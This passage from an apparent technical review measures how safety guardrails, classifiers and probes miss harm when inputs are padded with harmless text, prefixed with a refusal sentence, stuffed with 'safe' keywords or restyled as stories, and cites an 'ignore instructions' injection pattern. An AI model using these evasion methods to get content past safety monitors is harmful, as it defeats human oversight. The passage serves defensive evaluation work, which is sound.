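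The results do not show what causes the lean. It could come from dilution by harmless text, or from a shortcut feature if the guardrails learned in training to associate an encyclopedic tone with harmless text.

A change of style can also make some other classifiers more likely to judge a response harmless. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot responses in new styles. People who labeled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. When the responses were rewritten to read like stories, the share of harmful ones missed rose from 12% to 36% for the classifier supplied with the HarmBench test set, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for the open guardrail WildGuard. All three also raised fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 raised more, with its false alarm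 rate rising from 12% to 18%. Each percentage is based on 50 responses, so the smaller changes amount to only three to five responses.

*Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes a small trained classifier that caught 18% of 94 harmful instructions placed after long, harmless-looking text, while Llama Guard 3 caught 55%. Its developers think the classifier compresses the whole input into one summary, in which the harmless text dominates. Running it on the same instructions without the preceding text would test this directly.

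But added text does not always shift verdicts in the same direction. Among the 200 output flips that She and colleagues inspected, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", which is close to an even split. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) added irrelevant details, such as version numbers and review notes, to the written policy that a language model applies to an agent's transcript. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly towards "unsafe", and they suspect that the official-looking details made the policy seem stricter. Claude Haiku 5.5 likewise flagged more news comments when it could see the parent comment. The direction seems to depend on the classifier, the added text and where that text goes, so each developer has to measure it.

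### More reasoning and better instructions

She and colleagues tried two general remedies. The first was to let the GPT-oss models reason longer before answering. For GPT-oss-120B, this lowered the flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The team left GPT-oss-20B out of the results because it ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases, which would be a much bigger problem in a guardrail than the flips.

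The second remedy was a new prompt, which warned that the user's message might contain retrieved passages and told the guardrail to ignore them and judge only the request or answer. The flip rate fell slightly for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails. Many verdicts still changed with the passages even when the prompt spelled out what to judge, which largely resolves the concern about the original instructions.

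### What a low flip rate can hide

A classifier that calls everything safe has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that ignores all context, including context that should change its verdict. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore paired the invariance test with a "directional expectation test", in which the tester makes a change that should move the output in a known direction.

*DailySafe* (2026) provides a good example of such a test for conversations. In each of 60 cases, it kept the user's final request fixed and edited one earlier message so that a danger was either present or absent. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan in 17% of trials when the danger was present and 85% when it was absent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3% and 73%. Both models were acting as chatbots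 rather than classifiers, but the same design would work for a guardrail. If a classifier's verdict doesn't change with either irrelevant passages or the height of the vehicle, the classifier isn't using the conversation.

Flip rates also include noise. Language models can give different verdicts on identical input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four models that judge the quality of chatbot answers and found that between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Weng and colleagues measured noise of 0.7% to 6.8% for safety judges and subtracted it from the flip rate. The correction can be large. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning flipped 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but 6.8% flipped with no rewording.

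She et al. ran their guardrails at temperature zero and treated them as deterministic, so noise could explain part of the lowest flip rates, which were around 3%. Noise can't easily explain the 7.3-point rise in missed harm, because rerunning a guardrail on the same inputs can change individual verdicts but not the expected number of misses.

The flip rate also gives a borderline case the same weight as an obvious one. To separate the two, Weng and colleagues used transcripts that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard, and called a transcript clear if the labels agreed. Under rewordings that kept the policy's meaning, 18% to 43% of flips, depending on the judge, were on clear transcripts, where a flip should worry a developer most.

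### A checklist for the paired test

The test doesn't need a huge sample, because it compares the verdicts on each target with and without the added text. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of 500 harmful targets, and the added text makes it miss 36 it had caught and catch 14 it had missed. Recall falls by 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Using two separate samples of 500, one with added text and one without, would give a margin of about 5 points, too wide to tell whether recall had fallen.

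1. Use both harmful and harmless targets. Take most of the harmless ones from ordinary traffic and report any deliberately alarming ones separately, since their flip rate is probably higher than normal.
2. Run each target alone at least three times, to find out how many verdicts change without any added text.
3. Vary the amount of added text, from the bare template to one passage and then up to the longest context the classifier will receive in use.
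4. Vary the topic, with some passages related to the target and others chosen at random. Have people label a sample of the combined texts to confirm that the additions are neutral.
5. Vary the position. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that language models generally detected harmful sentences best at the start of a long input and worst at the end. The template that She and colleagues used puts the query last.
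6. Include some pairs in which the added text should change the verdict, as in the garage example.
7. Report recall and the false positive rate with and without the added text, along with the number of flips in each direction. Do this separately for each role the classifier will have and at the threshold it will use.

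## Telling dilution apart from sheer length

Adding harmless text to a harmful message dilutes the harm and also makes the input longer. If only dilution lowers a classifier's accuracy, it should still catch the harm in a long input that is harmful throughout, but it would miss some if length itself lowers accuracy.

### One passage, surrounded or repeated

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu used this difference to separate the two effects. They took about 15,200 passages labelled harmful or harmless from 17 public test sets and placed each one in neutral text to make an input of a set length. The lengths doubled from 256 words up to 32,768. The passage went at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. They took the neutral text from English Wikipedia and removed every piece that any of several guardrails flagged. Each passage appears at only one length, once with random neutral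 text and once with neutral text on a similar topic, which gives 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs per length.

As a control, the team repeated each harmful passage until the input was as long as the ones with harmless filler. This matched the length without diluting the passage.

Average recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768 on the filled inputs, and from 85.4% to 67.5% on the repeated ones. If the 17.9-point fall on repeated inputs measures the effect of length, length accounts for about a third of the 50.9-point fall on filled inputs, and dilution accounts for the rest.

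This split is only rough. Repetition gives a guardrail many chances to detect the harm, which could hide part of the effect of length. But a passage repeated hundreds of times is a strange input, which could lower recall. The control also removes the Wikipedia text, so it can't distinguish dilution from the effect of an encyclopedic tone.

Another way to isolate dilution is to hold length constant and vary the harmful share. Ghorbanpour and Fraser did this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, building prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens from random numbered sentences and asking three small open language models to list the harmful ones. At every length, recall rose as the harmful share went from 5% to 50%. When they instead kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, both recall and precision fell. The models still listed about the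 right number of sentences, but more of those were harmless. A guardrail only has to detect whether the input contains any harm, so dilution may affect it less than it affected these models.

### Large differences between guardrails

*LongGuard* reports results for 15 guardrails, counting the strict and loose settings of two Qwen3Guard models separately. Recall fell by 50.1 points on average, with individual losses ranging from 14.8 to 86.3. The table shows seven of the 15 guardrails. "Safe recall" is the share of harmless inputs that a guardrail labels safe.

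| Guardrail | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Change in safe recall | Unparseable at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | −26.8 | 39.7% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.0% | 36.9% | 16.9% | −32.3 | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | +6.1 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | +6.0 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | +10.5 | 0.0% |
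| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | +10.6 | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | −1.2 | 6.5% |

Safe recall changed by only 1.3 points on average because it rose in some cases and fell in others. It rose in 11 of the 15 cases, by about 8 points on average, because the guardrails labelled more of everything safe. In the most extreme case, ShieldGemma flagged nothing at the two longest lengths, so its safe recall was 100% and its recall was zero. Guardrails in the retrieval study also leaned towards "safe", and a lower threshold may recover some of their lost recall too. Llama Guard 3's false positive rate, for instance, fell from 7.9% to 1.8%, which leaves some room to flag more.

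In the other four cases, safe recall fell mainly because the guardrails stopped producing usable answers. The team counted any reply without a readable verdict as an error, so an unreadable reply to a harmful input counted as a miss and one to a harmless input counted as a false alarm.

Unreadable replies explain only part of WildGuard's collapse. At 32,768 words, it flagged 2 of the 2,200 harmful inputs. If about 40% of its replies to them were unreadable, as in the benchmark overall, it labelled about 1,300 of them safe. Inputs this long probably exceed the limit of Mistral 7B, the model WildGuard is built on, but recall had already dropped to 13.7% at 4,096 words, far below that limit. An operator would also have to decide how to handle unreadable replies. Blocking every input that produced one would stop about 40% of the longest inputs, including harmless ones.

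OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lost the least recall, 14.8 points, and unreadable replies could account for up to 6.5 of those points. Most of the loss came when the length last doubled, with recall falling from 78.6% at 16,384 words to 68.9% at 32,768. At 20 billion parameters, it is the largest guardrail in the test, and its base model reasons before it answers. But GuardReasoner and Nemotron Reasoning also write out their reasons, and they lost 43.9 and 62.7 points, so reasoning alone does not prevent large losses.

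Recall also fell when the team replaced the Wikipedia text with three other kinds of filler, using 800 of the passages and six guardrails. With real chats from WildChat, recall fell from 68.7% at 256 words to 44.0% at 2,048 and 27.3% at 32,768. With computer code it fell from 83.7% to 49.0%, and with Chinese Wikipedia from 71.7% to 38.7%. Each figure is based on only about 50 harmful passages, so differences of a few points between fillers mean little.

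### Why harmless text takes attention

Nearly all current guardrails are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token and updates these lists in a series of layers. Within each layer, units called attention heads update each token's list with information from other tokens.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) explains how an attention head updates a token. The head computes a list of numbers called a query for that token, and two lists, a key and a value, for every token it can draw on. It combines the query with each key to score how relevant that key's token is. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The head's output is the weighted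 average of the values.

The weights always add up to one. Each additional token therefore takes some weight from the others, however low its score. Suppose an input contains 20 harmful tokens, each with 20 times the weight of a neutral token, and *n* neutral tokens. The harmful tokens' share of the attention is

(20 × 20) / (20 × 20 + *n*) = 400 / (400 + *n*).

| Neutral tokens | Attention on the harmful tokens |
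|---|---|
| 200 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 17% |
| 30,000 | 1.3% |

The harmful tokens are the same in every row. The head still gives each of them 20 times as much attention as any neutral token, but the neutral tokens get more attention in total because there are so many of them.

A head could compensate by giving the harmful tokens higher scores. A weight 20 times as large corresponds to a score advantage of about 3, because *e*³ is about 20. For the harmful tokens to keep 67% of the attention among 30,000 neutral tokens, each would need 3,000 times the weight of a neutral one, an advantage of about 8. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that a relevant token keeps its share only if its score advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

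Trained models have limited room for such increases. Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of code to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average gap was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, although one head reached 32.7. They also proved that if scores have fixed upper and lower limits, every token's weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows. In a small experiment, they trained a head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item at that size, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the set.

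### From attention to verdict

Chen, Wu and Hu looked for this effect inside six of their guardrails, which had lost about 50 points of recall on average. They measured how much of the attention from the last input token, where the guardrail computes its verdict, went to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. This attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest filled inputs, while attention to the filler rose. The fall is much smaller than the roughly fifty-fold drop in the calculation above for a similar increase in length, so some heads probably favour harmful text by far more than 20 to 1.

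The next step is the score margin, which is the guardrail's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The guardrail flags an input when the margin is positive. On harmful inputs, the average margin shrank in all six guardrails as the filler grew, and in several of them the margins of many inputs fell below zero. On the repeated inputs, however, attention to the harmful text was higher at the longest length than at the shortest, and most guardrails' margins stayed level or rose slightly.

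The team then compared attention, margin and recall across 48 combinations of guardrail and length. Attention correlated with margin at 0.76, and margin with recall at 0.88. But all three generally fall as inputs get longer, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Partial correlation removes the part of each quantity that length predicts. The partial correlations were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. If attention affected recall only through the margin, the last figure should be about 0.65 × 0.83, or 0.54, so the results fit the proposed chain.

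These results don't prove that more attention to harmful passages improves recall. The margin largely determines the verdict by definition, so we would expect it to correlate with recall. The 48 points come from only six guardrails, and correcting for length doesn't remove the differences between them. Better training might independently increase both a guardrail's attention to harmful passages and its recall.

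Changing what the guardrail can attend to is a stronger test. When the team hid all the filler in inputs of 8,192 words or longer, leaving only the harmful passage and the guardrail's own instructions, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of random filler visible, the guardrails flagged only 24.0% of the inputs. Shortening the visible text therefore helped only when the harmful passage stayed in view. Many of the 24.0% may be false alarms, since the same guardrails wrongly flagged 17% of harmless inputs in the main benchmark.

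### A few heads that find the harmful passage

Attention to the harmful passage is concentrated in a small number of heads. At 256 words, the top 5% of heads accounted for about 30% to 50% of it, depending on the guardrail. To find heads that reliably pick out harmful text, the team compared the attention each head gave to an average token of the passage and to an average token of filler, then kept the 5% that ranked highest across all lengths. Most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers. Even in the longest inputs, they gave more attention to an average token of the harmful passage than to one of filler, but the passage no longer received enough attention.

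Similar heads exist in the general language models that the guardrails were built from. The ranking of heads by attention to the passage was much the same before and after safety training, with a rank correlation of at least 0.75 in five of the six pairs and just under that in the sixth. Safety training seems to have strengthened heads that could already find relevant text rather than created new ones.

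The team then multiplied the attention that these heads gave to the harmful passage by 2, 4 and 8, which raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to an equal number of random heads had almost no effect, so these heads contribute to the verdict. But even 6.4 points is small compared with the 22 points gained by hiding the filler. One reason may be that the team changed only the attention of the last token, while filler also affects the other heads and the processing of earlier tokens. Both interventions require knowing where the harmful passage is, so they can test the explanation but can't serve as remedies in their present form.

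Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues report a similar failure in a search model in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). The model receives a question and a collection of documents, and has to name the document that answers the question. On one standard test, it named the right document for 95.8% of questions when the collection had 500 documents, but for only 0.2% when it had 10,000, or about a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it.

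They then scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the number of documents, much as the rule above would suggest, and let some layers attend to only a selection of documents. Success with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model. Both changes act directly on the attention weights, so the improvement is good evidence that dilution caused much of the failure. Unfamiliar length probably contributed too, since the model had been trained on only 256 documents at a time.

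### The effect of length by itself

Recall also fell by 17.9 points when the passage was repeated, which attention dilution can't explain. The team suggests that the text reached some guardrails' input limit or extended beyond the positions they were trained on.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that length reduced performance even where dilution was impossible. They took ordinary test problems and inserted filler between the information needed to solve each problem and the question. When essays used as filler brought the total to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on such problems fell by 24.2%.

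Next they masked the filler, so that no attention could go to it. The model then had the same text as in the short version, but with more distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy on the multiple-choice problems still fell by 21.1 points for Llama and 11.8 for Mistral 7B. On programming problems, Llama's accuracy dropped from 57.3% to 7.3%. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points when they moved the information next to the question and put blank space before both.

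Du and colleagues connect this to earlier work that attributes it to training, where models see some positions and distances much more often than others, which would be a form of distribution shift. The added length usually hurt larger models less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the multiple-choice problems and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9, though a Claude model of the same period lost 67.6. Most guardrails in *LongGuard* have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the smaller models Du and colleagues tested are the closer comparison.

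Recognising a harmful passage may not require the several steps of reasoning that these problems do. That could be why hiding the filler helped guardrails so much, while masking it left Llama and Mistral far below their short-text accuracy.

### Where the harmful passage sits

In *LongGuard*, the position of the harmful passage made a large difference to recall. A passage makes up the same share of the input wherever it is placed, so its share can't be all that matters. For user prompts, recall was higher when the passage came at the start or end than when it came in between, and the gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. For chatbot replies, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points, and the start was the best position at every length. At 32,768 words, recall for passages at the end of a prompt dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%, and that position lost most of its advantage.

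Researchers call the weakness in the middle "lost in the middle", and two recent papers explain it differently. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the structure of the transformer, arguing that the middle of the input has less influence on the output even before training starts and that the first training steps widen the difference. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to the training tasks. Tasks that require information from far back favour the start of the input, tasks that require recent information favour the end, and training on both produces the dip between them. Both explanations could be right, because training may build on a tendency that the structure already has.

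The effect of position has become much smaller in general language models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five different positions. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Earlier research had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Most models still did better when the document came first or last, but letting a model reason at length made its results vary less by position.

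Guardrails may not benefit as much from this progress. They tend to be small because they have to check every message quickly and cheaply, and long reasoning adds cost and delay. Their task is also less specific. A question specifies what the model should look for among the documents, whereas a guardrail has to detect many kinds of harm at once.

### Why one added passage did so much

In the retrieval study by She and colleagues, one Wikipedia passage caused most of the flips, and adding up to nine more caused few others. They concluded that length was probably not the main cause. The result also fits poorly with the attention calculation. With the weights used above, a 20-token query would get 62% of the attention alongside one 250-token passage and 24% alongside five, so the second to fifth passages together should do about as much damage as the first.

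The first passage may matter most because it changes the type of input. It turns a bare question into a document with a question attached, which is unlike most of what guardrails were trained on, and it introduces an encyclopedic tone. Later passages only make the input longer.

The direction of the flips suggests that dilution also played a part. As the number of passages increased from one to ten, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3. With one passage, flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so they had little net effect on recall. In these two guardrails, the first passage made the verdicts unstable, and the later ones pushed them towards "safe".

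Despite their different headline figures, the two studies also found similar losses on shorter inputs. Even the shortest filled inputs in *LongGuard* usually contain some Wikipedia text, and at 256 words recall was already 9.4 points lower than on the repeated passages. Missed harm in the retrieval study rose by 7.3 points. *LongGuard*'s much larger losses came at lengths the retrieval study didn't test, since ten of that study's passages total perhaps 2,000 words. The retrieval study's template also puts the query last, after the word "Question:", which marks its location for the guardrail. The harmful passages in *LongGuard* had no such label, and most were not at the end.

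### What pasted filler leaves open

The inputs in these tests combine harmful passages with unrelated text, such as a harmful request in the middle of an article about a river. In a real conversation, earlier messages may prepare for the request and later ones may return to it, which would give a classifier more evidence than an isolated passage. An attacker could also use earlier messages to make the request look innocent. The WildChat test used real conversations, but the harmful passages still came from elsewhere.

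The choice of filler may have made the losses larger. The team removed every piece of Wikipedia text that a guardrail flagged, which protects the labels but leaves text that guardrails rate as especially safe. Such text may push verdicts towards "safe" more than ordinary text would. The filler's topic also had a small effect: recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with filler on the same topic as the harmful passage than with random filler. This was unexpected, because related filler should compete more strongly with the passage if attention is all that matters. The team suggests that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to the risk.

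Artificial tests can also make models look better than they are. Gollapudi and colleagues describe a search model that scored almost perfectly on a standard test of finding a planted sentence in a long text. On real search questions, its success rate fell from 93.8% with 500 documents to 16.0% with 10,000. Similarly, a veiled threat in a heated argument is harder to tell apart from its surroundings than a blatant request for a bomb recipe among encyclopedia articles. The loss in real conversations could therefore be smaller or larger than 50 points.

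Developers can narrow down why a particular classifier misses harm by scoring the same harmful messages alone and with three kinds of filler of equal length: blank space, harmless conversations from their own platform, and encyclopedia articles. If recall falls with blank space, the cause is probably mainly length, although blank tokens also take a little attention. If it falls further with conversations, that suggests dilution. If articles lower recall more than conversations do, the classifier has probably learned to treat an encyclopedic tone as a sign of safety.

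## Training on inputs that resemble real conversations

A classifier that has learned to treat an encyclopedic tone as a sign of safety will make mistakes on short inputs as well as long ones. The tone is a shortcut feature, a surface cue that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. Such cues cause errors under distribution shift, when the inputs a classifier receives in use differ from its training data.

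Suppose the word "exploit" appears in 90% of harmful training texts and 5% of harmless ones. A classifier that only looks for this word has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on those texts, which may look good enough to release. A company then uses it on a chatbot for security engineers, where the word appears in 60% of harmless conversations but only 30% of harmful ones, because attackers there choose their words carefully. The false positive rate rises to 60% and recall falls to 30%. Dilution doesn't cause these errors, since the classifier detects the word however much text surrounds it.

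Added context gives such cues more chances to appear. If 2% of harmless messages contain "exploit", independently of each other, about 33% of conversations with 20 harmless messages will contain it. Cues that suggest safety accumulate in the same way, so the same classifier can raise false alarms on some long conversations and miss harm in others.

### Shortcuts in toxicity classifiers

Research on shortcut features predates chatbot guardrails. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) cites studies from 2018 onwards in which language classifiers relied on these features, and a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues that grouped such cases under the name "shortcut learning". In toxicity detection, the usual example is the name of an identity group. If comments that mention a group are toxic more often than average, a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

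A 2021 test set based on Civil Comments sorts comments into 16 groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on these comments, and it labelled 92.6% of all comments correctly but only 59.0% in its worst group.

They then searched for the cues automatically. A language model wrote small programs to detect surface patterns, and statistical tests selected the patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another model edited each pattern out of real comments while trying to preserve the meaning, to see whether the classifier's score changed. The search found ten patterns that BERT relied on. Six involved identity words, and one was frequent use of "you", the same cue that Yue and Vance found in Claude Haiku 5.5. The editing step is needed because a classifier may not use a pattern that exists in its data.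 In two collections of texts labelled positive or negative, none of the 13 patterns they tested this way had a significant effect.

To weaken the cues, they retrained BERT's last layer on a sample in which each pattern appeared equally often with both labels. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 71.8%, but overall accuracy fell to 91.0%. Another method that used the same patterns had a clearer drawback. It raised fewer false alarms than a version based on single words in all eight non-toxic groups but missed more abuse in all eight toxic ones, so a cue that misleads a classifier in some cases may still help it in others.

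### Shortcuts in guardrails

Guardrails have similar problems, partly because developers often use language models to write the training examples. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that the harmless prompts in WildGuard's training data tend to be questions and the harmful ones tend to be commands. The five items most strongly linked to the "safe" label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

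The team appended up to 100 safe-linked words, in no sensible order, to 683 harmful prompts. The number of prompts missed by NemoGuard, a guardrail from Nvidia, rose from about 40 to 135, and the number missed by WildGuard rose from about 5 to 20. Dilution may explain some of this, since a hundred words can easily outweigh a one-sentence prompt. The team also ran the opposite test, using nonsense made of harmful-linked words, and both guardrails generally flagged more of it as the number of words grew.

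They also tried to subtract the keywords' effect from WildGuard's scores. Reducing the influence of harmful-linked words raised precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Doing the same for safe-linked words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. As with the toxicity classifier, removing a cue after training reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

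Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, distinguish a shortcut from dilution more clearly. They found 10,651 refusals among the replies to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data, all labeled "harmless". In the training data of GuardReasoner, another guardrail, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful", so harmless refusals outnumbered harmful ones by about 172 to 1. A classifier that learned these odds would need very strong evidence of harm elsewhere in a reply to label it harmful despite a refusal.

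The team therefore put "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" in front of 282 replies that really were harmful. WildGuard had originally flagged 67.4% of them. With the refusal added, its label changed from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the 282, so it lost more than half of its correct flags. The team also tried three control sentences, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of France. Only 0.7% of the replies flipped with any of the three. The controls diluted the replies about as much as the refusal did, so the refusal itself must have caused the flips.

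Two guardrails trained on Aegis 2.0 data were much steadier. At least one of three refusal sentences flipped their verdicts on about 5% of harmful replies, compared with 4% to 5% for the control sentences. The dataset includes 5,200 added harmless replies that handle dangerous requests in more varied ways, such as explaining the danger or offering an alternative. These additions probably helped, though the guardrails also differ from WildGuard in other ways.

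Real conversations contain many refusals. A chatbot may refuse a request and then comply when the user rephrases it, and a guardrail that has learned to associate refusals with safety might judge the whole conversation safe because of the first refusal. Feng and colleagues put the refusal inside the reply being judged, so refusals earlier in the conversation still need to be tested separately.

They also repaired the guardrails without retraining, by switching off the attention heads and other internal units most involved in the shortcut, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. Across seven guardrails, the average share of harmful replies for which a refusal at the start could flip the verdict fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 hardly changed, so precision must have fallen somewhat.

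### Alarming surroundings

A guardrail can also use the user's request as a cue when judging the reply. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages, reports Llama Guard 3's verdicts on replies with and without the request. When the request was harmful and the reply harmless, the guardrail wrongly flagged the reply in 4% of cases with the request and 1% without it. When both were harmful, it flagged the request but not the reply in 16% of cases with the request and 26% without it. The benchmark's developers call this reliance on the request a shortcut, because they think most of the replies can be judged harmful or harmless without it.

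Even so, including the request lowered the miss rate by 10 percentage points and raised the false alarm rate by only 3. Whether that helps an operator depends on how often the chatbot complies with harmful requests. If 50 of 1,000 replies to such requests are harmful, including the request catches about 5 more harmful replies and wrongly flags about 28 more harmless ones.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a larger effect. The request changed the verdict on the reply in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several similar guardrails, compared with 6% for the paper's own guardrail, which estimates how well the whole text fits harmful and harmless examples. Guardrails with separate instructions for judging requests and replies largely avoided the problem. In another test, which revealed prompts a tenth at a time, the conventional guardrails' scores often jumped as soon as an alarming phrase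 appeared.

Security work is especially likely to set off false alarms. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes training data for defending AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The attacks often contain phrases like "ignore instructions" and tend to come at the end of the input, where tool results appear. Tasks such as checking a user's permissions also appear too often among the attacks. An agent trained on such data may refuse an ordinary request to check permissions and obey an attack that avoids the usual phrases.

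Probes can rely on keywords too. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telltale words lowered the ROC-AUC of safety probes on several language models from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful evidence would score about 0.5, so the remaining words must have pushed the probes toward wrong answers.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues trained cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short inputs, then tested how well the probes handled long ones. Keywords are of limited use in this task because defenders of computer systems use much the same vocabulary as attackers.

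The training data included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. It also covered "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, then chose the best run and its threshold using a separate validation set that contained only short prompts. The test set added long prompts, more multi-turn conversations and disguised attacks.

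The team made the long prompts by combining coding questions and attack requests with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An attack request could come at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

All the probes compute scores for each token from the activations in one middle layer of Gemini and differ mainly in how they pool these scores. The linear probe takes a plain average. An attention probe uses several heads, each of which takes a softmax-weighted average as a transformer's attention heads do, so it is vulnerable to the same dilution. The team's MultiMax probe instead takes the highest token score in each head and adds these up. Their rolling attention probe computes the weighted average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one.

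Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and ended with one that uses both the largest and smallest values across all tokens. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Weighted error |
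|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Attention, short training | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention, long training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
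| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

The two attention probes in the table have the same design, but the one trained on short inputs missed 87.9% of long attacks, while the one trained with long inputs missed 1.3%. A probe that uses softmax pooling can therefore detect long attacks if its training includes long inputs. The second probe apparently learned to give the harmful tokens enough extra weight to outweigh hundreds of thousands of others. But this training cost 22 times as much. The activations for such long prompts did not fit in the chips' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out.

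The rolling attention and AlphaEvolve probes came close to this result after training only on short inputs. However, AlphaEvolve's search received feedback on some long prompts, so long inputs influenced that design even though the final probe was not trained on them. The rolling attention probe is therefore better evidence that a change of pooling can replace most of the compute-intensive training on long inputs. On other datasets, where the training and test texts came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs, so the new pooling rules seem to help with unfamiliar lengths rather than with classification in general.

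### Why one design flagged most long prompts

The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. Maximum pooling causes more false alarms on longer inputs. At 900,000 tokens, even two chance triggers per million tokens would flag about 83% of harmless prompts. The probe also adds up the peaks of its heads, which can come from 20 unrelated places in the code. In the rolling attention probe, a stray high score is weighed against the scores of neighbouring tokens.

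The problem did not show up in the short validation set, so the team's procedure set a threshold far too low for long prompts. Chance may also have made the figure worse. The ten-head version flagged only 7.8%, and results for several MultiMax designs varied widely between training runs.

A single overall score can also hide the opposite failure, where a classifier misses most long attacks. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a lower weight, the ordinary attention probe had an error of 0.94%, close to the rolling attention probe's 0.88%, even though the ordinary probe missed 92% of long attacks.

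### Multi-turn conversations and the cascade

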